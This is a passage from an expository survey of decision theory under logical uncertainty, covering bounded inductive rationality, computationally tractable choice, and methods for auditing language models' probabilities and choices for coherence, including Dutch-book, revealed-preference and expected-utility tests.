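Suppose a hypothesis promises 0.8 every day while the agent estimates 0.6. If the tests yield 0.5 on average, the record falls by an average of 0.3 per test and reaches about −30 after 100 tests, so the agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis. If the tests yield 0.8 on average, the record has no downward trend. If the record does not fall without limit, the agent must raise its estimate to at least 0.8 on all but finitely many days. The ban on overestimation then requires its average reward to be at least 0.8.

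A hypothesis here has a role similar to that of a trader in logical induction. If a trader gains without limit, the reasoner's prices fail to reflect a pattern, and if the agent rejects a hypothesis whose promised rewards are delivered, the same is true of the agent's choices. However, the definition of exploitation counts gains in worlds that are merely plausible and lets conditional bets lapse, whereas a hypothesis's record counts only rewards that the agent actually received.

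This solves the problem of the two notes. If we divide the payoffs by 10 dollars, the 10 is worth 1 and the 5 is worth 0.5. Every test of the hypothesis "take the 10 and promise 1" yields the promised 1, so the agent can reject it on only finitely many days. The agent must then earn 1 on average, which means taking the 10 on nearly all days.

#### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction among hypotheses each day. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent takes the option the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance, for instance 1/(n × i²) on day n for the ith hypothesis.

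The allowances on day n add up to about 1.64/n. A hypothesis can spend only the money it has, so the agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total of all allowances. This total is about 12.3 after 1,000 days, or 0.012 a day, and about 23.7 after a million days, or 0.00002 a day. The average overestimation therefore cannot stay above any fixed positive amount.

Each hypothesis still receives an unlimited total over time, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the agent rejects a hypothesis on infinitely many days, the hypothesis must have had too little money to bid its promise on those days, so it must have lost an unlimited amount in tests, as the coverage requirement specifies.

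The tests become rare. By day 1,000,000 the first hypothesis on the list has received about 14.4 in allowances. If it always leads to a reward of 0, and other hypotheses always bid at least 0.5, it can have won at most 28 auctions. An agent that explored on 1 per cent of days would have followed it 10,000 times. In the auction, the agent tests whichever hypothesis wins, so there are no separate exploration days.

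If each hypothesis the agent covers runs within a given time limit, the agent can run within that limit multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that some extra time is unavoidable in nearly all cases.

#### Betting on digits of pi

Suppose on day t the agent chooses between a sure reward x, which varies from day to day, and a bet that pays the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ, which is 0 or 1. Nobody knows how to predict such digits quickly, so the agent should bet when x is below 1/2 and take the sure reward when x is above 1/2.

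The ban on overestimation alone does not ensure this, because an agent could always bet and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1. The hypothesis "take x and promise x" always has a record of exactly 0, so the agent must eventually estimate at least x every day and earn that much on average. But the agent could still do this by always taking the sure reward.

If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests of the hypothesis "bet on the digit and promise 0.49" pay 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent must therefore eventually estimate at least 0.49 every day. The same argument works for any other promise below 1/2. In the long run, the agent must earn on average at least the larger of x and 1/2 each day, which it can do only by making the sensible choice on nearly all days.

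For example, if x alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, always taking x earns 0.45 on average and always betting earns 0.5. The agent learns to bet when x is 0.3 and take x when it is 0.6, which earns 0.55 on average.

Two theorems generalise the example. If a fast program can pick out an option each day that guarantees a given reward, the agent earns at least that reward on average. If the option's rewards are unpredictable within the available time and have a known mean, the agent earns at least that mean. By the first theorem, an agent that can always decline to bet will do no worse in the long run than if it had declined, so it is protected from Dutch books in the long run.

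These theorems also cover the decision of whether to calculate. Suppose the agent faces a new box like Lipman's every day, cannot predict its digit, and can pay someone with a faster computer 3 dollars to find it. Paying for the digit brings in 190 − 3 = 187 dollars on average, and taking the box directly brings in 180, so the agent learns to pay on nearly all days. If the digit cost 12 dollars, it would learn to take the box directly. The agent tests the hypothesis "calculate first" like any other, so it does not have to work out the value of calculating in advance.

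#### Offers that depend on the agent

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider an offer that defeats a logically omniscient agent. The first option pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and otherwise 0. If the agent believed it would choose the first option, it would conclude that the second was worth 1 and switch, so its belief would be false.

Their agent avoids the contradiction because it does not need to know what reward the other option would have given. It receives 0 whenever it takes the second option, while "take the safe option and promise 1/2" always yields the promised 1/2, so it learns to take the safe option on nearly all days. Much research on learning from repeated choices instead uses regret, which compares the agent's rewards with those that other options would have given. The agent's regret is 1/2 every day, although it could not have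 received more.

In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, the agent likewise learns to choose what the predictor rewards. This requires the predictor to be right on test days too. The inductor that could not predict exploration days does not meet this condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

#### Games between two such agents

If two of these agents play a game against each other every day, almost any reasonable outcome is possible. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with these rewards:

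| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.7 each | 0 for the cooperator, 1 for the defector |
| **Defect** | 1 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator | 0.3 each |

A player can guarantee itself at least 0.3 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, the usual name in game theory for a result that allows a wide range of outcomes. For any mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself, there are two agents of this kind whose play comes arbitrarily close to that mixture. Conversely, each agent always earns at least its guaranteed amount in the long run.

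The players can therefore learn to cooperate nearly all the time, even though each cares only about the current day's reward. They may also learn to defect nearly all the time. Cooperation lasts only if an agent that tests a hypothesis such as "defect and promise 1" finds the promise false, which requires the other agent to defect on enough of the same days. If one agent's tests were independent of what the other did, defecting would earn 1 on nearly every test and cooperation would break down.

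Levine describes a different way for programs to cooperate, in which each can read the other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which also keeps the agent off the bridge. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists. Levine suggests that a program facing an unfamiliar opponent could use a logical inductor's price for "the opponent will cooperate" before any proof is available. The program would still need a rule for choosing with that price, and it would meet the difficulties above if the opponent's action depended on its own.

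#### Limits of the theory

The requirements concern only long-run averages, so they do not constrain a decision the agent faces once. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell us at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, or how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Their agent must learn to treat distant binary digits of pi as even bets, but it doesn't have to do so at first.

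The coverage requirement can also be dangerous, because the agent must keep testing a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, however badly earlier tests went. The theory assumes that rewards are never below 0 and that there is always another decision, so it cannot represent a test that destroys the agent.

The theory does not guarantee that the agent's estimates are coherent either, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether one could add requirements that do. They conjecture that one could build such an agent from a logical inductor that sometimes randomises its actions, but they do not think rationality should require randomising.

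### When the agent has to choose quickly

Even an agent with exact probabilities may not have time to find the best option, especially when it must make many decisions whose results affect each other. Suppose an investor whose utility is the square root of total income faces two decisions. Each is a choice between a sure 50 dollars and a gamble on the same coin toss. The first gamble pays 110 dollars on heads, and the second pays 110 dollars on tails.

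| Choice | Income on heads | Income on tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sure payments | $100 | $100 | 10.00 |
| First gamble only | $160 | $50 | 9.86 |
| Second gamble only | $50 | $160 | 9.86 |
| Both gambles | $110 | $110 | 10.49 |

An investor who considers each decision separately refuses both gambles, but the best choice is to take both. With 100 such decisions, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations of choices.

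Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, studies which expected-utility maximisers can choose in polynomial time. He first assumes that the agent treats its decisions symmetrically, like an investor who does not care which asset a dollar comes from. He proves that, if P ≠ NP, such an agent can always choose the best option in polynomial time only if its utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision. An agent with this kind of utility behaves as if it considered each decision in isolation, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. An investor who cares only about total income meets this condition only if they are indifferent to risk, so the investor with square-root utility does not meet it.

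Without symmetry, the agent's utility need not be fully separable. Camara gives the example of a consumer who chooses where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to buy a winter coat. For each possible location, the consumer can make the sunscreen and coat decisions separately, and then pick the location. Camara represents such cases with a graph that links two decisions if their effects on utility are not separable. He proves that the agent can choose quickly if the graph is sparse enough, meaning that its Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

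Camara's converse theorem in *Tractable Choice*, that no other utility functions allow fast choice, assumes a strong form of the exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. The theorem therefore no longer rules out other utility functions, and some with slightly denser graphs may allow fast choice.

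The refutation has no practical effect on present decisions. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that a similar algorithm, which OpenAI published in October 2026, does no better than trying every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Camara's theorem about symmetric decisions assumes only P ≠ NP, which remains open.

Camara then considers utility functions that do not allow fast exact choice. For many of them, he proves that no fast method can both guarantee a fixed fraction of the best achievable payoff and make choices consistent with maximising any expected utility. The proof assumes that polynomial-time programs cannot solve all NP problems, even with some extra advice for each input size. Some fast methods, using greedy rules or partly random choice, do guarantee at least half of the best payoff, but their choices break the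 axioms that a representation theorem requires.

One might object that these results concern the worst case. Camara describes a program that solves 99 per cent of problems in a minute and takes a year on the rest. An agent could stop the program if it hasn't finished after a minute and pick a reasonable option. Camara agrees this is sensible, but the agent would not be an expected-utility maximiser, because the standard definition requires the best choice every time. An agent with little time should therefore not reject a good approximate method just because its choices break the axioms.

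### What the agent should do next

The approaches lead to different instructions in three simple cases. In the first, someone offers the agent Lipman's box once. In the second, the agent can buy a new box with an unpredictable digit every day for 3 dollars. In the third, the agent faces, every day, the offer that pays 1/2 or a prize depending on its own program.

| Approach | One box | A new box every day | The offer that depends on the agent |
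|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's axioms | Take the box | Take exactly the full boxes, and never pay for a digit | No consistent answer |
| Impossible worlds fitted to choices | No instruction | No instruction | No instruction |
| A logical inductor's prices | Take the box if today's price is above 50 cents | Use a price that tends to 90 cents, and work out separately whether to buy the digit | Depends on the inductor and on how the agent explores |
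| Bounded inductive rationality | No instruction | Buy the digit on nearly all days | Take the safe 1/2 on nearly all days |

Savage's instruction is the best one for the first two cases, but an agent that cannot compute the digits cannot follow it. For the single box, an agent can use the inductor's rule, but the rule depends on a price that the criterion does not constrain on any particular day.

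An agent facing one box therefore has to find a price some other way, such as by treating the digit as typical. It could check this assumption by working out the first 20 or 30 digits by hand and counting the 1s. It needs only enough evidence to be confident that the price is above 50 cents, and the check is worthwhile only if it costs less than the 10 dollars that knowing the digit would be worth.

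## Testing AI agents for exploitable bets and for choices that fit a utility function

Unlike a logical inductor, a language model does not list its prices, so an auditor has to ask it for probabilities or watch what it chooses. No finite set of answers can show that a model is a logical inductor. But two or three answers can be enough to violate de Finetti's standard, and the auditor can measure the violation without knowing which events will happen.

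### How to run the audit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, worked out a procedure and applied it to forecasts of stock returns. An auditor can follow it in five steps:

1. Pick a question with a few possible outcomes and treat each outcome as a state. Andrews and Sarkar use a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its last 60 daily returns. The result is below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1, which makes four states.
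2. Write one question for each event, meaning each set of states. Four states give 14 events, leaving out the impossible one and the certain one.
3. Ask each question in a new session, with the same background information, the same role for the model and a request for four decimal places.
4. Treat each answer as the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the event happens, and compute the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee.
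5. Repeat the round several times, and compare the profit with what rounding and random variation could produce on their own.

In the fourth step, the bettor chooses a number of shares bᵢ for each event i, with a negative number for shares it sells. Its profit in state j is

b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in state j and 0 if it does not. The bettor wants its worst profit over all states to be as high as possible, and may buy and sell at most one share in total. Without that limit, it could turn any guaranteed profit into an arbitrarily large one by multiplying its bets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets no limit and therefore treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no finding.

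This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves it in time polynomial in the number of events and states. But the number of states can grow quickly. Four trading days with four ranges each give 4⁴ = 256 states.

In one case from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave "between −1 and 0" a probability of 0.4000, "between 0 and 1" a probability of 0.3833, and "between −1 and 1" a probability of 0.8167. The first two events make up the third, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy 100 shares in each part and sell 100 shares in the whole:

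| Return on the next day | 100 shares of "−1 to 0", bought at $0.4000 | 100 shares of "0 to 1", bought at $0.3833 | 100 shares of "−1 to 1", sold at $0.8167 | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | −$40.00 | −$38.33 | +$81.67 | $3.34 |
| −1 to 0 | +$60.00 | −$38.33 | −$18.33 | $3.34 |
| 0 to 1 | −$40.00 | +$61.67 | −$18.33 | $3.34 |
| Above 1 | −$40.00 | −$38.33 | +$81.67 | $3.34 |

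The bettor traded 300 shares, each worth at most a dollar, so the profit is about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. This rate also measures how far the model's answers are from coherent ones. If the model raised its first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowered the third by the same amount, they would add up, and no smaller adjustment would be enough.

A profit of zero means that some probability function fits all the answers, but the test doesn't cover events the auditor left out. Adding events can raise the profit but never lower it, so scores from different sets of events are not comparable. Rounding answers to four decimal places can produce a profit of at most 0.005 cents per dollar, so a profit of 1.1 cents reflects a real inconsistency. The profit is only a measure of inconsistency, since nobody trades at the model's probabilities.

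### What fifteen models scored

Andrews and Sarkar used 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, with two stocks on each date. The models saw a stock's last 60 returns but not its name. With the variations described below, the study needed 365,100 answers from 15 models.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored best, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked. The profit was at least 0.1 cents in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 1 cent in six. Mistral Small 3.2 scored worst, with an average of 19.9 cents.

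Accuracy varied far less than coherence. The study measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, where lower is better. The more coherent models were usually also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Several models have training data that extend past the dates in the sample, so some of them may have seen the outcomes, which would affect accuracy but not the validity of the coherence score.

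GPT-OSS-120B did worse when the events had richer logical connections. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 events about two stocks jointly, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.24 cents. Adding events can only raise the profit, so they also compared sets of equal size, each with four events about one stock and four joint events. In some sets, the four joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events, and these sets gave a profit 0.10 cents higher than the others. The same comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.21 cents.

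Irrelevant remarks did more damage. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, and the profit rose most, about tenfold, when the note said that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%" or that they felt optimistic. It also rose significantly when the note said that they had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. A number would have this effect if it pulled every answer towards itself, because an event and its opposite can't both be 70 per cent likely.

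Telling the model how many of the 60 returns fell in each range lowered the profit, even though the information was useful. Telling it to count them itself raised the profit a great deal, and so did adding a news headline.

Random variation explains little of this, since 95 per cent of the answers were identical in all five rounds. When the model got all 14 questions in one query, the profit fell to roughly what rounding would produce. So GPT-OSS-120B can give consistent answers when it gets the questions together. An auditor who asks everything at once would miss the inconsistency that appears whenever different users, or an agent at different steps of its work, ask related questions separately.

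### Noise, wording and the way of reading off a probability

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) show how to separate inconsistency from noise. They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text, and the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In each of 480 pairs of questions, one question asked whether a label applied and the other asked whether it did not, so the two probabilities should add up to 1.

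Jev's probability sums missed 1 by 0.064 on average. Li and colleagues asked it every question twice and used the differences between its answers to estimate how far a coherent model with the same random variation would miss. Jev's error was about five times that estimate. It also gave too much probability to single labels, so its three probabilities added up to 1.14.

Qwen's result depended on the method used to obtain its probabilities. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation missed 1 by 0.293 when they were read from the model's internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" as its first word, and by 0.122 when the model was asked to write them down. An auditor should therefore report the method together with the score, since a language model has no single number that counts as its betting price. With the first method, Qwen answered no to both a statement and its negation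 in 196 of the 480 pairs. A program that acts on such answers would do opposite things depending on whether its author asked about the statement or its negation.

A model that answers near 0 or 1 has little room to be inconsistent, so it looks more coherent than a hesitant one. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the two models on pairs where they gave similar probabilities. They repeated the comparison without labels such as "contradiction", whose negation is a double negative. Jev was still more coherent in both cases.

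*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten fixed checks instead of a set of events. One requires that P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). The paper measures profit by having a bettor trade with an automated market maker, a program that raises its price as the bettor buys, so errors in probabilities near 0 or 1 yield more profit. Suppose a model gives a claim and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, or of 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs have sums 0.1 away from 1, and the linear program above would give both a profit of 5 cents. The market maker loses about 1 cent per dollar of subsidy on the first pair and almost 6 cents on the second.

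OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, was more inconsistent than the 0.5-and-0.6 example on 58 per cent of negation pairs built from prediction-market questions. Paleka and colleagues built forecasters from eight language models, with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and excluded those less accurate than random guessing. Among the remaining forecasters, the conditional check above predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.92 between inconsistency and Brier score on the prediction-market questions. The other checks predicted accuracy poorly. On questions written from news articles, forecasters that did worse on the negation check were, if anything, slightly more accurate. They caution that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

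They also tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent. They asked it related questions, calculated the coherent probabilities that a bettor's trades would move the market to, and used those as its forecasts. This made it more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent passes the negation check perfectly.

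### Purchases and portfolios

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes the audit as one of three tests, each based on a representation theorem. Savage's theorem concerns a ranking of every possible act, but these three theorems apply to finite lists of answers or choices. Each gives a condition that the choices satisfy if and only if some objective explains them all, so a model that passes a test cannot fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same data. All three tests can be run without knowing the right answers.

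The second test, for choices that fit a utility function, uses a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. The auditor gives the model a budget and a list of prices, records what it buys, and repeats this with other prices. If the model buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, this shows that it ranks the first at least as high as the second. The choices fail if they show this ranking, directly or through a chain of purchases, but the model also buys the second bundle when the first would have cost less. Afriat proved that the choices pass exactly when they maximise some utility function that increases with the amount of each good.

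Suppose a model has 10 dollars. When tea costs 2 dollars and coffee 1 dollar, it buys 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee. When the prices are swapped, it buys 2 of tea and 4 of coffee. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 8 dollars. Each purchase therefore shows that the model prefers the bundle it bought to the other one, so no utility function fits both purchases.

Afriat's efficiency index measures the size of such a mistake. It is the largest fraction e at which the contradictions disappear if a bundle counts as affordable only when it costs at most e times the budget. Here e is 0.8, and Andrews would use 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 as the penalty. The index can miss a contradiction when a bundle costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this.

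In a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which Andrews describes, GPT-3.5 had average indices above 0.997 in four areas, better than those of human subjects in similar experiments. Each choice involved only two goods and there were few budgets, so the test was not very demanding.

The third test comes from a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito and covers beliefs and utility together. The model divides a budget among shares that each pay 1 dollar in one state. Suppose there are two states, one where a claim A is true and one where it is false. The model has 100 dollars, a share in A costs 60 cents, and a share in "not A" costs 40 cents. It buys 120 shares in A and 70 in "not A". Later, with 10 dollars and the prices swapped, it buys 7 shares in A and 12 in "not A".

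These choices pass Afriat's test, because the model could not have afforded the first bundle with the second budget. But no cautious expected-utility maximiser would make them. Holding more shares in A than in "not A" at odds of 60 to 40 requires giving A a probability of at least 0.6, while holding more shares in "not A" at odds of 40 to 60 requires giving A a probability of at most 0.4. Echenique and Saito's condition generalises this comparison to any number of states and purchases, and a linear program can check it. Choices satisfy the condition exactly when they maximise expected utility for some positive probabilities and some utility function that rises with money and never becomes steeper.

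| Test | What the model provides | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti | Probabilities for related events | One probability function fits all the answers | Whether the probabilities are accurate, and whether the model acts on them |
| Afriat | Purchases at various prices | One utility function fits all the purchases | Whether the model wants what its user wants |
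| Echenique and Saito | Portfolios of shares that pay in different states | One probability function and one utility function together fit all the choices | Whether either of them is sensible |

A model that assigns a range of probabilities to a claim can fail the third test even though its choices follow a reasonable rule, and a range can be reasonable for a claim the model hasn't worked out. Andrews notes that tests for such agents exist too. Echenique and Saito also have a version of the test that lets the value of money differ between states, but choices then no longer determine a unique probability, for the reasons Karni gives.

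As of August 2026, Andrews had found no test of this third kind on a language model. He suggests using all three penalties in both training and evaluation, but only alongside other signals, because a model could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

### Testing the axioms of expected utility

Two 2026 studies test the axioms of expected utility one by one. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tests completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for choices among gambles with known odds. In every model family tested, models that reason in writing before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answer at once. Given a choice between 5 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of 100 dollars, a reasoning model tends to compute the average payoff and take the gamble.

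A prompt describing mild fear was enough to stop the same models from gambling altogether. The reasoning model Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a gamble with known 50-50 odds to one with the same prize and unknown odds. In the elicitation procedure that offers a choice between a prize on a claim and a prize on dice, a model that dislikes unknown odds will switch to the dice too early, so the procedure will understate the model's probability for the claim.

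Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and risk, answering with a single letter and no written reasoning. On an index that is 1 for perfectly transitive choices, the models scored between 0.957 and 1.000. They also rejected options that were worse in every respect. But features that should not matter affected their preferences. Moving an option to a different position in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the first two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two to the other. The models' rankings mostly stayed the same, so these errors change the choice only when two options are nearly equal.

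All twelve models avoided risk, but to different degrees, so different companies' models would choose different portfolios from the same list of investments. Buchanan and Foster then trained an open-weight model to have a risk attitude they had set in advance, and its choices closely matched the target. Satisfying the axioms therefore shows that a model's choices fit some preference, but not that this preference suits the person who delegated the choice.

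Language models' choices are not transitive on every subject. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presented five models with pairs of short stories about moral violations. Models answer the same question differently each time, so the study compared the frequencies of their answers with three statistical models of a noisy ranking. The choices often fitted no ranking. A language model can combine returns and risks by a formula because they are numbers, but it has no comparable way to rank betrayal against cruelty.

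### Whether actions follow the stated probabilities

A model can state coherent probabilities and then ignore them when it acts. One way to check is to ask the model for a probability, record its action separately, and look up the outcome. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) assumes that a genuine report of a belief should contain everything the agent knows that bears on its choice. Once we know the report, also knowing the action should not help us predict the outcome.

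Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to each of 200 claims and bets on 100 of them. If 80 of the claims it bet on and 60 of the others are true, its stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since 140 of 200 is 70 per cent. But its bets reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out, so those probabilities are not the beliefs behind its bets.

Another check gives the model an explicit rule, such as "act if the probability is above 80 per cent", and estimates from its behaviour which threshold it used. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the two thresholds can differ. The more capable models' stated probabilities were informative about the world, and even weak models' actions varied in a way that a single hidden degree of belief could explain. But the models did not necessarily choose by first producing that probability and then applying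 the rule.

The gap also exists inside a model. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a probe, a small program trained to read a model's estimates directly from its internal activity. The model did not fully turn these estimates into good moves. It also did not fully act on estimates it had put into words, so a probe that found the wrong signal would not explain the whole gap.

An auditor should run the Dutch book test on an agent's choices as well as its statements, by offering it bets on the same events at fixed prices. Suppose the agent says that A and "not A" are each 50 per cent likely, but would pay 70 cents for a share in either that returns $1 if it wins. Its stated probabilities pass the test, but it would lose 40 cents by buying both shares.

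### Training models against bounded traders

Andrews proposes penalties, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports the results of training a model with them. The paper limits the size of its traders' bets rather than their computing time. A trader of class k may bet on at most k sentences, linked by a rule of inference that uses at most k premises. Class 2 covers a sentence and its negation, or one sentence asked in two ways. Class 3 covers a conjunction and its parts. A model counts as understanding a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no trader of class k can guarantee a profit above ε.

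For a fixed k, a program can check this in polynomial time, whereas checking full coherence is NP-complete. As in logical induction, restricting the traders makes the standard feasible. But these traders seek a guaranteed profit at one moment, not gains that add up over time.

The paper argues that ordinary training leaves models open to trades across different phrasings. Suppose a body of text has two authors. One always asserts a claim and usually writes formally, while the other always denies it and usually writes informally. A model trained to predict this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.7 when asked formally and 0.3 when asked informally. Each answer correctly predicts what an author writing in that style would say. But a trader who buys a share at 30 cents through the informal question and sells one at 70 cents through the formal question keeps 40 cents whether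 or not the claim is true. Training on more text of the same kind does not close this gap.

The first experiment nearly ended the project, because the plan was to stop if the median guaranteed profit was below 5 cents per dollar staked. It was below that for all four models tested, which had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the highest median was 2.4 cents. A later look at the data showed larger profits from asking the same question in Russian and in English, about 15 cents on average for the smallest model and 6 cents for the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but its answers allowed a guaranteed profit of more than 40 cents on which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer.

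The remaining experiments trained models on factual questions, with or without a penalty equal to the trader's profit. The first number in each pair in the table is for models trained without the penalty:

| Model and training | Median profit on negations, in cents | Mean profit across phrasings, in cents | Accuracy on new facts | Runs that stayed sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, penalty only | 33.1 → 0.3 | 9.4 → 4.3 | 86% → 79% | About half of 4 |
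| Qwen2.5-1.5B, penalty and truth term | 28.2 → 0.15 | 11.6 → 4.1 | 83% → 85% | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, penalty and truth term | 11.8 → 0.0 | 5.9 → 3.0 | Fell to 51% in one run | 2 of 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, penalty and truth term | 8.6 → 0.0 | 12.5 → 6.1 | 78% → 82% | 5 of 6 |

With the penalty alone, some models became coherent but uninformative. Some answered 0.5 to everything, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts. Adding a second term, which rewarded accurate probabilities on claims of known truth, mostly prevented this in the small model. The same settings failed in the 7-billion-parameter model, which missed three of the criteria set in advance. Two small follow-up trials with different settings produced no collapse, but they are weak evidence because each had only two runs.

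Another experiment kept the accuracy term but left out the traders. The profit on negations still fell from 28.2 to 11.8 cents, so part of that improvement did not depend on the traders. The profit across phrasings did not fall, which suggests that the traders are needed there. In a separate experiment, a small network had to find profitable bets among decoys by itself. It learned to put 75 per cent of its budget on the profitable ones, up from about 50 per cent, and training against it worked about as well.

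A coherent model can still be wrong. A trader cannot make a Dutch book against a model that consistently believes the Earth is flat. An audit can therefore mislead. In the paper's first experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly perfectly while being almost totally certain on most questions, including many about invented people and places. An auditor should therefore also report how far a model's probabilities lie from 0.5, and compare its probabilities on questions it could know the answer to with those on questions it could not. SmolLM3-3B, another of the four models, was much more confident about real facts than about invented ones, as it should be.

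Coherent probabilities are still preferable in general because correcting incoherent ones reduces squared error whether the claim is true or false. If a model prices A at 0.40 and "not A" at 0.30, raising both by 0.15 makes them coherent and lowers the sum of squared errors from 0.45 to 0.405 if A is true and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false. The improvement is only 0.045 in either case, and the correction can still push an individual answer to the wrong side of 50 per cent. When the researchers corrected an untrained model's answers in this way, the share of right answers rose from 53 to 61 per cent on negations but fell from 50 to 47 per cent on pairs of phrasings.

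Training on outcomes can also reduce incoherence without penalizing it. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and its violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks decreased.

### Auditing beliefs about mathematics

Most of these tests concern stock prices, elections, documents and everyday facts. They test logical uncertainty only by checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model that gives 0.8167 to an event and 0.7833 in total to its two parts has missed a simple logical consequence of its own answers. The tests do not show whether a model has sensible probabilities for claims that it could in principle work out, since no amount of computing would tell it something like tomorrow's stock return.

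Chess comes closer to the case of unproved claims, because the rules already determine whether a position is won. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that a strong chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. They didn't need to know which evaluation was right, or to play better than the engine, to detect the inconsistency.

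In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave each a probability of success and then tried them all over about three weeks. The researchers removed conjectures that someone else had already settled or that were badly stated, which left 87. The model had given these an average probability of 61.7 per cent, and it settled nine of them, or 10.3 per cent.

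There need not be a Dutch book against these probabilities, since the conjectures are mostly unrelated. But a trader who sold the model one share in its success on each conjecture would have collected 53.67 dollars and paid out 9. A logical inductor must eventually stop giving traders this kind of pattern to exploit, but de Finetti's test cannot detect it. The model was better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating their probabilities. When a conjecture it settled was compared with one it did not, the settled one had the higher probability about 71 per cent of the time. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75 per cent or more, and five of the other 70.

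The model chose the conjectures itself, which favours those it had overrated, and some were closely related. Its probabilities also concern whether it will prove a conjecture, not whether the conjecture is true. It might give a conjecture a probability near 1 of being true but a much lower probability of being proved in its own attempt.

An auditor could test beliefs about mathematical truth directly by replacing the stock returns with digits. The 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 has ten possible values, which give 1,022 events such as "the digit is odd" or "the digit is less than 3". The auditor would ask the model about some of these events in separate sessions, giving it no calculator and a fixed limit on reasoning, then compute the guaranteed profit as before.

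The auditor should count all ten values of the digit as states, although arithmetic allows only one of them. The profit then measures whether the model's answers are consistent with each other given what it has worked out. If the true value were the only state, the profit would measure only whether the model can compute the digit.

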